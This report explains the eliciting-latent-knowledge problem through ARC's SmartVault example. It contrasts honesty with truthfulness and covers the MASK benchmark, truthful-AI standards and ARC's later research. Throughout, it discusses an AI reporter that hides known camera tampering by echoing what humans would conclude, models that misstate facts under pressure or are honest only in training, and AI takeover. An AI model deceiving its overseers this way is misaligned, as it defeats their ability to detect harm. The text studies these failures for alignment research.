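# Eliciting What an AI Model Knows Versus Getting True Answers

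## Honest answers and true answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about facts that humans cannot observe or check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. The concern is that a system good at forecasting the effects of its actions may have information about those effects that never appears in anything people can observe. Ordinary training does not reliably get the system to report that information.

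Solving the elicitation problem would make a system's answers match what it believes. Those beliefs could still be false, so an honest answer could be false too. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Definitions of "honest" and "truthful", along with ARC's own example, make their disagreement easier to follow.

### The SmartVault

ARC's example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The system's core is a *predictor*, a learned model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the developers train another model to imitate those judgments. A search procedure then tries many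 action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast this second model rates highest.

Nothing in this loop depends on the diamond itself. A plan that protects the diamond can produce the same video as one that swaps it for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera, and many plans are too complicated for a person to follow step by step. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because the owner would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

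But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber is about to hack the camera, its computation must take the hack into account. ARC proposes that the developers attach a *reporter*, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no" while the video looks fine, the developers can reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

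The diamond's presence is a *latent variable*, a fact that the person asking cannot observe directly. It may be latent for the machine too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams its laser-scan data to a human operator. Both receive the same data, and neither observes the scanned objects directly, but the drone's software can estimate shapes and distances from data that mean nothing to the operator.

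### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. In ARC's baseline strategy, a weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is clumsy and obvious on video. People label what happened, and the developers train the reporter to match the labels. They hope it will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that people can't follow.

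Two very different reporters would do well in this training. To describe them, ARC supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in space. The human's variables might include the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

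The *direct translator* computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond and checks which of the human's options covers that location. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions from the predictor's internal state, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for proposed solutions, illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical video. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, because its answer depends only on what a person would see. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second.

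Training never covers that second world, because every training question is one that a person watching the video answers correctly. Copying the person and reading off the predictor's picture of events therefore both give the right answer. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, and here neither reporter makes any. Which reporter training produces then depends on other features of the process, such as a tendency to favor simpler models, and Christiano and colleagues found no guarantee that it would be the translator. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of this result, with an "evaluation simulator" that can copy any fallible grader, human or not.

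The tie holds only if the labels and the predictor are both correct on every training question. Where the people labeling the videos make a mistake, the simulator copies it and scores better than the translator. ARC mostly sets these mistakes aside, arguing that there are plausible ways to make them very rare and that the tie is a hard enough problem without them.

The predictor's mistakes can also lead training to penalize honest answers, though they get less attention. One of ARC's proposed improvements is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the outcome using their knowledge of what they did. Christiano and colleagues note in passing that the operator may find a trick that also fools the AI. The direct translator would then do what its designers wanted by reporting what the AI believes, but training would penalize it because the answer is wrong.

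### Defining the two words

ARC judges a reporter by whether it gives answers that the AI model knows to be worse than some alternative, but it doesn't formally define "knows". Friedl and colleagues are more exact. They use two causal models, each a set of variables with arrows showing which variables influence which others. One describes the world as it is, and the other describes the world as the AI system represents it. A question is about the value of some variable Y, and an answer gives a value y.

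- The answer is **truthful** if Y really does equal y.
- The answer is **honest** if y is the most probable value of Y under the system's own model, given what the system observes. In symbols, Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every other possible value y′, where Pr_A stands for the system's own probabilities.

"Belief" here means a best guess. A weather system that gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20% is honest when it answers "the sun is shining". Even if its probabilities are well calibrated, such answers will be wrong 40% of the time. Friedl and colleagues chose the single best guess, rather than requiring the system to state its probabilities, because today's language models mostly make plain assertions. They note that other readings of a question would need another definition of honesty.

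Both words also apply to whole systems. An honest system gives honest answers under every change in its circumstances, including changes that never came up in training. A human simulator can therefore give thousands of honest answers about easy cases without being an honest system. The definitions also assume that the system and its developers share one set of variables, so they don't cover ontology mismatch, where a model divides the world into concepts that have no exact human counterpart.

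Honesty is always attainable on these definitions, because a system can always report its best guess, but truthfulness may not be. Friedl and colleagues show why with two football referees ruling on offside. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and makes a wrong call when they slip, though nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report. Both referees are honest, and both calls are false. Better information would have prevented the first error, but the second referee already had the information he needed and misjudged its source.

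The meaning of "truthful" varies in the wider literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls a statement "truthful" when the speaker believes it, even if it is false, which is close to what Friedl and colleagues call honest. In this report, "truthful" means that the answer matches the facts.

### Report error and belief error

A wrong answer can arise in two places. A *report error* is a mismatch between what the model says and what it believes, and a *belief error* is a mismatch between what it believes and what is true. Each can occur with or without the other, which gives four combinations. In the SmartVault they look like this:

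- **True belief, faithful report.** A robber takes the diamond, the predictor represents the theft, and the reporter answers that the diamond is gone.
- **True belief, unfaithful report.** The predictor represents the theft, but the video still shows a diamond and the reporter answers "yes, it's there". This is the failure that ELK is about.
- **False belief, faithful report.** The robber uses a method that the predictor has wrong, so the predictor represents the diamond as safe. The reporter passes this on. The answer is honest and false, and a perfect direct translator would give it too.
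- **False belief, unfaithful report.** Suppose the robber leaves a glass copy that any jeweler would recognize by its glint. The predictor forecasts the glint correctly but represents the stone as real. A reporter that simulates a jeweler answers "no, that's a fake". The answer is true, and it misreports what the model believes.

In the last case, two errors cancel out. This happens with people too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner in the Spanish Civil War believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins. He tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery, intending to mislead them. But the comrade has gone to the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there.

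*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two errors separately in real systems, using 1,500 test cases about facts with known answers. For each case, the researchers asked a language model about the fact several times in a neutral way and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They also gave the model a prompt with some incentive to misstate the same fact. They measured honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the fact.

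Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they show that accuracy can improve while honesty gets worse. The AI company Anthropic has since used MASK scenarios in the same way, and treats a pressured answer that contradicts the neutral one as a fault, whether or not it counts as a lie.

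MASK would not detect the failure that worried ARC, however. It uses the answers a model gives when it isn't pressured to answer differently as a proxy for the model's beliefs. A human simulator's neutral answers are already the ones a person would give, so MASK would record those as the model's beliefs and detect no dishonesty.

### How the two errors combine

Suppose a system that answers yes/no questions has false beliefs about 8% of them and reports its beliefs unfaithfully on 5% (the figures are invented). Because there are only two possible answers, an unfaithful report of a false belief is true, so an answer is wrong only when exactly one of the errors occurs.

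How often that happens depends on which beliefs are reported unfaithfully. If the two errors are independent, the share of wrong answers is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.122, or 12.2%. If every unfaithful report concerns a false belief, the share is 3%.

| Belief | Report | Answer | Share if errors are independent | Share if every unfaithful report falls on a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Faithful | True | 87.4% | 92% |
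| True | Unfaithful | False | 4.6% | 0% |
| False | Faithful | False | 7.6% | 3% |
| False | Unfaithful | True | 0.4% | 5% |

If someone solves ELK and every report becomes faithful, the system is wrong exactly when its beliefs are wrong, on 8% of questions. In the independent case, this lowers the share of wrong answers from 12.2% to 8%, and no further work on elicitation can lower it more. In the other case, it raises the share from 3% to 8%.

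A human simulator could easily produce that second result, even though it looks perverse. It gives the answer a person would give, so its error rate is the human's error rate. Its answer departs from the model's belief exactly when the human and the model disagree, and on a yes/no question one of the two must then be right. In the table's last column, the humans are wrong on 3% of questions, all of which the model also gets wrong, and the model is wrong on 8%. Elicitation therefore raises the error rate from 3% to 8%. This could well happen on questions that people can check, but ELK is meant for questions that they can't. If people would be wrong on 30% of those and the model still on 8%, elicitation would cut the error rate by almost three quarters.

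For yes/no questions in general,

P(wrong answer) = P(report error) + P(belief error) − 2 × P(both).

Removing all report error leaves an error rate of P(belief error). This is lower than the original rate only if fewer than half of the unfaithful reports occur when the model's belief is false, that is, if P(report error) is more than twice P(both).

Usually nobody knows how the errors overlap, so it helps to have a limit that holds regardless. Suppose that neither error occurs on some question. Then the answer matches the belief and the belief matches the fact, so the answer is true. Every wrong answer must therefore involve at least one of the two errors. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and so

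P(wrong answer) ≤ P(report error) + P(belief error).

The limit is 13% with the figures above, and the system reaches it if the two errors never occur on the same question. A perfect solution to ELK would reduce the first term to zero and leave the second unchanged. The limit also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, where a second error does not necessarily cancel the first. For example, the model may believe that the diamond is in the robber's van while the reporter answers that it is in the vault, when it is actually at the bottom of a river.

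## The case for asking only what the model knows

ARC's problem covers the reporter's mistakes but not the model's. ARC makes a serious argument for this limit in the appendices to its 2021 report, which describe what a solution has to achieve and which dangers it should prevent.

### What counts as a solution

Christiano and colleagues begin with what they call the unaligned benchmark, the model that a developer would train without any special effort to make it honest. Training lowers this model's *loss*, a number that measures how badly it does its task, such as forecasting video. To solve ELK, someone has to supply a modified model that does the same task and can then answer a question in ordinary language, along with a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The modified model must meet three conditions:

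- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
- When somebody does ask, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some alternative.

The conditions on time and loss exist because of competition. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on predicted results will be very effective, and that someone will deploy them despite the risks. Some developers would give up honest answers if getting them made forecasts slower or worse. Under these conditions, the honest system will forecast about as well as the benchmark, but it need not have fewer false beliefs.

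ARC's condition on answers is looser than Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, under which an honest system always gives its most probable answer. A predictor that puts the chance of a theft at 55% would be dishonest by their definition if it answered "no theft". It would probably still meet ARC's condition, because it hardly "knows" that "no theft" is the worse answer.

A demand for true answers would have been hopeless under ARC's research method, a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to make the builder start over. If the builder had to guarantee true answers, the breaker could win every round by having the robber leave an encrypted note and asking what it says. Christiano and colleagues mention encryption as something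 that could stump both the human simulator and the direct translator. A wrong guess about the note doesn't violate ARC's condition, since the model has no better answer to give.

### When a model counts as knowing

ARC doesn't expect to have a formal definition of "knows" until somebody solves the problem. For now, Christiano and colleagues list seven features of a case that together make it compelling evidence against a proposed method. They don't claim that knowledge always requires all seven, and they leave the final decision to human judgment.

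Four of the features prevent a breaker from winning on a quibble. The question must be unambiguously about something in the world, both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples. The two answers must be very different, so a slightly inaccurate estimate doesn't count. The thing in question must have observable effects that people roughly understand. And the AI must understand how people use the relevant words well enough to answer correctly whenever people can work out the answer themselves and training rewards a correct answer.

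The remaining features connect knowledge to training and matter most for what ELK can achieve. Suppose a robber feeds the camera a recording of the previous night, in which a moth crosses the lens at 3:12. The question is whether the camera is showing a recording.

- This fact must matter to the loss. On a night with the recording, the best forecast has a moth in it at 3:12, and on any other night that forecast would score badly.
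- Some feature of the model's computation must track the fact reliably, and the model must achieve a lower loss because of it. There might be a group of activations that is high when a recording is playing and low otherwise, and that determines whether the model forecasts the moth.
- The same feature must be helping in the case at hand. Tonight the model forecasts the moth, and the forecast scores well because the camera really is showing a recording.

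If the reporter then answers that the video is live, it is hard to maintain that the model didn't know otherwise, even if it never put the fact into words. Christiano and colleagues think the problem extends beyond video predictors to any system that has gained knowledge useful for its task through gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to lower its loss.

This kind of knowledge can be incomplete. Once the recording is playing, the footage is the same whether the robber takes the diamond, drops it or loses his nerve. Tracking the recording lowers the model's loss, but working out where the diamond has gone doesn't lower it further unless the camera later shows the trick. The model may therefore have only a vague guess about "Is the diamond still there?" but a firm answer to "Does the video show what is happening in the room?" An honest answer to the second question would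 still expose the tampering.

### Narrow elicitation

ARC asks for honest answers only to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. It calls this "narrow" elicitation. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts, report events they have no way to ask about, or answer questions framed in a mistaken theory, such as whether miasma caused an outbreak of flu.

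An example from Christiano and colleagues shows where the limit falls. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged one of his neurons. The AI may attribute his answer to randomness, since people expected no further explanation. But if Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, people would explain his answer by saying that he learned it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and this machine makes him say "Paris", the AI would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it in school.

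The most important questions are therefore about why things look normal. A camera may show a healthy, cheerful person because there is one in front of it. It may also be pointing at a moving picture, an automaton or an actor, or somebody may have replaced its data in transit. Christiano and colleagues want the AI's answers to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all of these alternatives. They would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an explanation of the automaton, as long as people learn that the ordinary explanation is false.

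"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that there is a good chance narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If an AI keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser, their future selves can answer the hard questions about what they want. Safety in this sense shouldn't involve borderline cases, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

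### Why the knowledge is there when the AI plans the deception

A camera that stops showing the room could show almost anything, and it keeps showing a diamond on a pedestal only if someone or something arranged that. In the SmartVault, searching for the plan with the best-looking forecast can lead to a plan that fakes this image.

Suppose the search chooses a plan that lets a robber take the diamond while a stored picture of it replaces the camera's feed. The search chose this plan because the predictor forecast that picture. If the predictor had not accounted for the substitution, it would have forecast an empty pedestal, and the search would not have chosen the plan. So the plan was chosen because of the same information that an honest reporter needs.

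The best reason for asking only what the model knows is that every trick the search finds to fool people depends on the predictor predicting how the trick will look, which gives the reporter something to report. This remains true as predictors improve and the tricks can become more elaborate. Extra cameras don't have this advantage, since a better predictor can also predict how to fool them.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explanation for general readers, describes a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI isn't fooled, and it could be intelligent enough to stop him easily. But training rewarded the AI for footage that satisfied people, and helping the thief produces such footage.

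Christiano and colleagues think these cases have the most at stake. They write that every counterexample to a proposed ELK method can be traced to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly takes power from humanity. Such a takeover would be a much bigger problem than an AI that is merely wrong about diamonds.

The argument doesn't reach false answers that arise in other ways, and a system could meet ARC's success condition perfectly and still give them:

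- The model never learned the fact. Someone may have invented a new cutting tool after its training ended.
- It learned something false, perhaps from a manual that gives the wrong weight limit for the pedestal's alarm.
- The fact has no effect on anything the model observes, so training never corrects whatever the model happens to believe about it.
- An outside attacker out-thinks the model, and carries out a theft that it didn't foresee.

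### A counterfeit that training never corrects

The case of a fact with no observable effect is less obvious than the others, and a simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 SmartVaults, and that thieves have found a new synthetic stone that looks identical to a diamond on camera. They have swapped it for the real diamond in 100 of the vaults, so the true rate is 1 in 100. The predictor learned about counterfeiting from older, cruder fakes, and it puts the chance of a swap at 1 in 10,000. (All the figures are invented.)

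Let p be the predictor's probability that a given vault contains a fake. The probability it assigns to a piece of footage v is

P(v) = p × P(v | swap) + (1 − p) × P(v | no swap).

The fake and the diamond look the same, so P(v | swap) and P(v | no swap) are equal. P(v) therefore does not depend on p.

By Bayes' rule, the predictor's estimate of the probability of a swap therefore stays at 1 in 10,000 after any amount of footage. Training cannot correct the estimate either, because the loss depends on how well the predictor forecasts the footage, and a predictor with the right value of p would make exactly the same forecasts and get the same loss.

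If the company asks how likely it is that a particular diamond is real, an honest reporter answers 99.99%, but the correct figure is 99%. Among 10,000 diamonds, the company would expect one fake when there are actually a hundred. The reporter still meets ARC's success condition, because the model doesn't know a better answer. The question is clear, but swapping a real diamond for a fake doesn't change the loss, and no feature of the model's computation tracks which vaults contain fakes.

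The mistake matters when a decision depends on the probability. If the company only wants a yes or a no, "Yes, it's real" is the best guess at both 99% and 99.99%, and it is wrong about the same hundred vaults either way. But suppose each diamond is worth $1 million, and for $1,000 a jeweler will inspect one and discover any swap in time to recover the original. If the chance of a swap is 1 in 10,000, an inspection saves $100 on average and isn't worth paying for. If the chance is 1 in 100, it saves $10,000. The honest answer of 99.99% therefore leads the company to skip inspections that are worth ten times what they cost.

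Different observations would help. If the predictor also had to forecast jewelers' reports, a wrong value of p would raise its loss, and training would push p toward the true rate. A small flaw in the fake would also help, but only slightly. If one fake in twenty gave off a telltale flash on camera once during the year, the company's cameras would record about five flashes in almost 88 million hours of video, which would give training very little to learn from.

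The situation changes if the SmartVault itself plans to swap in the same synthetic stone. The plan includes taking the real diamond off the pedestal, so the predictor has to represent a second stone to forecast that the pedestal won't be empty afterward. The final picture is the same as when a thief makes the swap unnoticed, but this time an honest reporter can reveal that the stone is a fake.

### Outside attackers and accidents

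In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that honesty won't protect people from everything. They write that an AI "completely oblivious to the possibility of an adversary" will not be able to defend anyone against one. They are discussing subtle manipulation. In their example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that will lead you, five years later, to devote yourself to making paperclips, without you noticing anything wrong at any stage.

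In their proposed defense, the AI would predict what you would come to value after seeing each of many possible advertisements, and you could then notice that only one of them leads you to value paperclips. The AI wouldn't have to explain how that advertisement works, but it would have to make these predictions about as well as the marketer can. They think the AI would most likely know in general terms that such an attacker might exist, but be unable to work out the attacker's options. They hope that general reasoning would be enough, which they call plausible but far from certain.

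They say something similar about their wider plan for using ELK to direct a powerful AI. People would use its honest answers to compare possible near futures and choose which future version of themselves, or which other person, to trust with the next decision. That person would choose in turn, and so on. Christiano and colleagues expect good results if the AI answers honestly, is as smart as unaligned AI and is at least minimally competent at reasoning about humans. For example, it needs to understand what people mean by "safe" and that they will be unhappy if they lose power.

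A solution to ELK would make the model honest. Its conditions on time and loss partly address the intelligence requirement, but they compare the honest model only with a benchmark that has a similar compute budget. A rival with ten times that budget might train a much more capable attacker, and a defender could meet all of ARC's conditions and still fail to foresee the attack.

Accidents get less attention in the report. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slight change in the atmosphere that would drive people mad too gradually for anyone to notice. The AI would have to be good at judging which changes are dangerous, or cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar ones. They regard this as a general challenge of fast technological change rather than an alignment problem as such. They expect a slow, conservative approach to work well enough because no intelligent opponent is involved.

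Judging from these passages, the argument from the AI's own planning covers only plans that look good because the predictor predicted how they would hide the damage. When an outsider's trick or an unexpected side effect hides the damage, the predictor may not have predicted this, in which case an honest reporter can't warn of it. If the damage also leaves no trace in what the model observes, the mistake can last indefinitely.

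The argument also weakens, for the same reason, once developers use the reporter's answers to choose between plans. Suppose they tell the search to pick the plan for which an honest reporter would give the highest probability that the diamond will be unharmed. Plan A has a 98% chance of leaving it unharmed, and the predictor estimates this correctly. Plan B shakes the pedestal whenever anyone comes near, which often leaves cracks inside the diamond that are too fine for the camera to pick up. Its real chance is 90%, but the predictor doesn't know about the cracks and gives it 99%, so the search picks plan B.

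Honest reporting removes the plans that the predictor knows to be harmful. The search then tends to favor the remaining plans that the predictor overrates, and the more plans it tries, the more likely it is to find a large mistake. So some of the AI's own plans still cause harm. This is less alarming than deliberate tampering, because no part of the system has found a way to hide the harm. A defender of ARC's position could add that the unaligned benchmark would have made the same mistake about the cracks. But a developer who relied on the honest answers would still end up with a cracked diamond.

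### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $274,000 for the best of them. ARC then tried a different approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing forecasts in which the diamond actually stays in the vault from those in which someone tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake. The idea is to understand why a model's outputs normally look good, and to raise an alarm when one looks good for some other reason.

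By June 2026 this work was "mostly on the back burner", according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview of the agenda at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC now concentrates on estimating how a neural network behaves from its internal structure, without running it on a large sample of inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why that would be useful for very rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 1 in 10^18, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10^18 tries. Someone who knew the three were independent could estimate each separately, with about three million tries in total.

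The clearest results so far concern much simpler networks than the ones companies deploy. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that such a method estimates the average output of wide, untrained networks of a basic type more efficiently than sampling does.

Christiano, who had left to work in government, returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He also expects that explaining why a model's predictions are good would let people tell when they will get worse in new conditions, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is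 in training. His example concerns dishonesty, but such explanations could also help with some false beliefs. In November, he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

The newer agenda still treats the model and the world differently. In the June overview, the Alignment Research Center researcher accepts that some facts, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, have to come from ordinary samples. He considers this safe because gradient descent may have shaped a model's parameters to fool people, whereas nothing has optimized the "parameters of nature" to do so. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of the model than of the weather. It is less convincing for counterfeit diamonds, because the thieves are part of the model's environment and are also trying to fool people,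 so an estimate based on last year's thefts will be wrong once they find a better fake.

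## The case for holding AI systems to the truth

If a company skips an inspection on the advice of its vault's AI system and loses a diamond, the loss is the same whether the system lied or was mistaken. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue that the harm a false statement does has little to do with what the AI system believed, and that society should judge AI systems by whether their statements are true. They were considering rules for products, while ARC was looking for a way to train a system. Under their proposal, certifying bodies would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on complaints afterward.

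### Negligent falsehood

Any system that says much will sometimes be wrong, so the proposed rule requires AI systems to avoid only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognized this. Judges would consider what information the system could get, how well current AI understands the topic, and how strict the field's standards are, but not why the system made the statement.

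Suppose the SmartVault's owner asks whether the pedestal's alarm will tolerate a heavier diamond. The vault's AI has read an old manual that misprints the weight limit, and it sincerely answers yes. The manufacturer has posted a correction online. The answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, and it would also satisfy ARC, since the AI doesn't know a better one. Evans and colleagues would call it negligent, because the AI could easily have looked up the correction. If the manufacturer had never noticed the misprint, Evans and colleagues would excuse the answer, since the AI had good reason to trust the manual.

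The counterfeit diamonds are a harder case. The vault's AI put the chance of a swap at 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 100, and footage could not correct the error. If jewelers had been publishing warnings about the new stone, and similar systems had read them and put the chance near 1 in 100, the AI's figure would count as negligent. Evans and colleagues would also hold developers responsible for information they should reasonably have given the system, so a developer couldn't avoid blame by not giving the AI the jewelers' reports. But if nobody had noticed the new stone yet, no one would be at fault under this rule, even though the figure would still be wrong.

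Evans and colleagues also doubt that anyone could enforce honesty on every AI product. To show that a system is dishonest, a regulator has to establish what it believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie without penalty might build one so opaque that the word "belief" barely applies to it. Large systems made of many parts raise a similar problem. If a company's spokesperson honestly repeats a claim that her colleagues know is false, the company has still misled the public. A truthfulness rule would hold the company responsible without anyone having to find out who knew.

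### How judges would decide

Judges must decide what a statement claims before they can score it. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring both readings and weighting each by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. The judges can use everything known when they decide, including evidence that emerged after the AI made the statement.

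To call a low-scoring statement negligent, the judges also have to show that AI could have done better. One way is to put the same question to similar systems. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales AI that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim was negligent if almost every other sales AI would describe the hats more accurately or say it didn't know. This comparison fails if every system in the market has the same incentive to exaggerate, so Evans and colleagues suggest a panel of benchmark AI systems trained to approximate the judges' scores. A statement would be negligent only if the judges and the panel both scored it below a set threshold.

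Suppose the threshold is 0.5 (the scores here are invented). The judges give the claim about the hats 0.1 and the panel gives it 0.2, so it is negligent. The vault's AI says that no tool can cut its glass. The judges, who have since heard of a new cutting tool, give this claim 0.1, but the panel, which hasn't heard of the tool, gives it 0.9, so the claim is false but not negligent. A year later, an updated panel would know about the tool, and the same claim would break the rule. Evans and colleagues intend the standard to rise in this way as AI improves.

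They accept that a system may be able to be completely honest but not completely truthful. They reply that a system doesn't have to know everything, because it can decline to answer or admit that it is unsure. It can even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees.

Hedging helps only when the system is unsure about the claims it might get wrong. A vault system that gives a fake diamond a 99.99% chance of being real will not hedge. Evans and colleagues suggest testing for calibration, which means that claims given 90% probability turn out true about 90% of the time. But to test the vault system's calibration, someone has to find out which diamonds are real.

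### Facts that the judges can't observe

A truthfulness rule needs judges who understand a topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. In 2021 this was usually possible, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected that to change. If judges penalize claims they can't check, people lose the benefit of what the AI knows, but if they accept those claims, the AI can lie freely.

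In the SmartVault example, judges who see only the hacked video would rate the human simulator as truthful and penalize the direct translator for saying something false. A panel of AI systems trained on human labels may well do the same, and a developer who trained on these verdicts would be rewarding the human simulator for a false answer.

Later evidence helps with some of these cases. If a jeweler examines the stone next year, the judges can correct their verdict and retrain the system. This won't help if the AI has irreversibly taken power by then, the outcome ARC most wanted to prevent. For claims that people can't check even later, Evans and colleagues suggest having trusted AI systems evaluate untrusted ones, or developing tools that reveal what a system is computing. But to trust the first evaluator, people would already need some way to tell that it was reporting what it knew, so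 a truthfulness standard doesn't remove the need to solve ELK for such questions.

A truth standard also requires somebody to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues worry that a government or company could capture the judging body and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even a well-meaning body could entrench today's mistakes. Evans and colleagues propose that the body treat many verdicts as provisional, avoid relying heavily on precedent, and concentrate on egregious falsehoods. An honesty standard is safer in this respect, because comparing an AI's statement with its belief doesn't require an official position on, say, whether minimum wages cause unemployment. But it does require a judgment about what the AI believes, and a captured body could abuse that too.

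### A broader definition of honesty

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that the trouble comes from defining honesty as merely saying what one believes. Friedl and Ward co-wrote the paper that supplied the narrower definition used so far, but here they and Nejati-Mehr want one that explains why people value honesty. On their account, an act is honest toward someone insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. A reason is objective if a fully informed bystander would take it into account, so a liar who wins someone's trust hasn't been honest.

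For conversation, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues adapt the rules of cooperative speech that the philosopher H. P. Grice set out in 1975. Under Grice's rules, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, be relevant and clear, and not say anything they believe false or lack adequate evidence for. By this standard, speakers can be dishonest even when they believe what they say. In an old story, persecutors row up to Saint Athanasius and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows past them. He believes his answer and it is true, so he satisfies both the narrow definition of honesty and Evans and colleagues' rule. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues still call him dishonest because he withholds what his listeners need.

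They add their own maxim, Consideration, which says that a speaker shouldn't assert something if she has reason to believe the listener wouldn't rely on it, given her evidence and what is at stake for him. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. She can leave her own umbrella at home, but she shouldn't simply tell Bob "it won't rain" when he is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, because she knows that some of her careful beliefs turn out wrong.

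Suppose the AI in the SmartVault correctly gives a diamond a 99% chance of being real. "Yes, it's real" is its best guess, so that answer is honest on the narrow definition. But a 1% risk makes an inspection well worth its cost, so the owner wouldn't want to rely on a plain yes. Consideration requires the AI to mention the risk, and would also rule out the answer based on the old manual if the AI had reason to think the manual might be out of date.

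Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge a speaker's honesty by what she has reason to believe, and they accept that an honest speaker may rely on an unreliable source. In their example, a Greek general tells her king that they will win a battle because her oracle said so. If she believes that the king trusts oracles too, she is honest, however unreliable the oracle is. The vault that mistakenly puts the probability at 99.99% is in the same position. It has no sign that its figure is wrong, so it passes this richer test of honesty as easily as the narrow one. Evans and colleagues' rule would still count it as negligent if comparable systems could recognize the error.

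Evans and colleagues raise another worry about honesty standards, *strategic delusion*. If training rewards a system both for making a false statement and for being honest, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues answer with the case of a detective who cannot lie and has to get past a flat-earth society's lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the Earth is flat. Each thing he says that evening is honest taken alone, but it is part of a deception he planned beforehand, and a fully honest agent wouldn't have taken the pill. This answer is good when a system sets out to delude itself, but less convincing when training produces the false belief by accident or a developer plants it, because then the system hasn't planned anything.

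The definition may also not apply to ARC's reporter. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that trust makes sense only toward something we can appropriately treat as a person, and that a pure prediction tool can only be reliable or unreliable. ARC's reporter extracts answers from a video predictor, so the obvious measure of its reliability is how often those answers are right, which is close to what Evans and colleagues wanted to measure.

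### Accuracy and honesty under pressure

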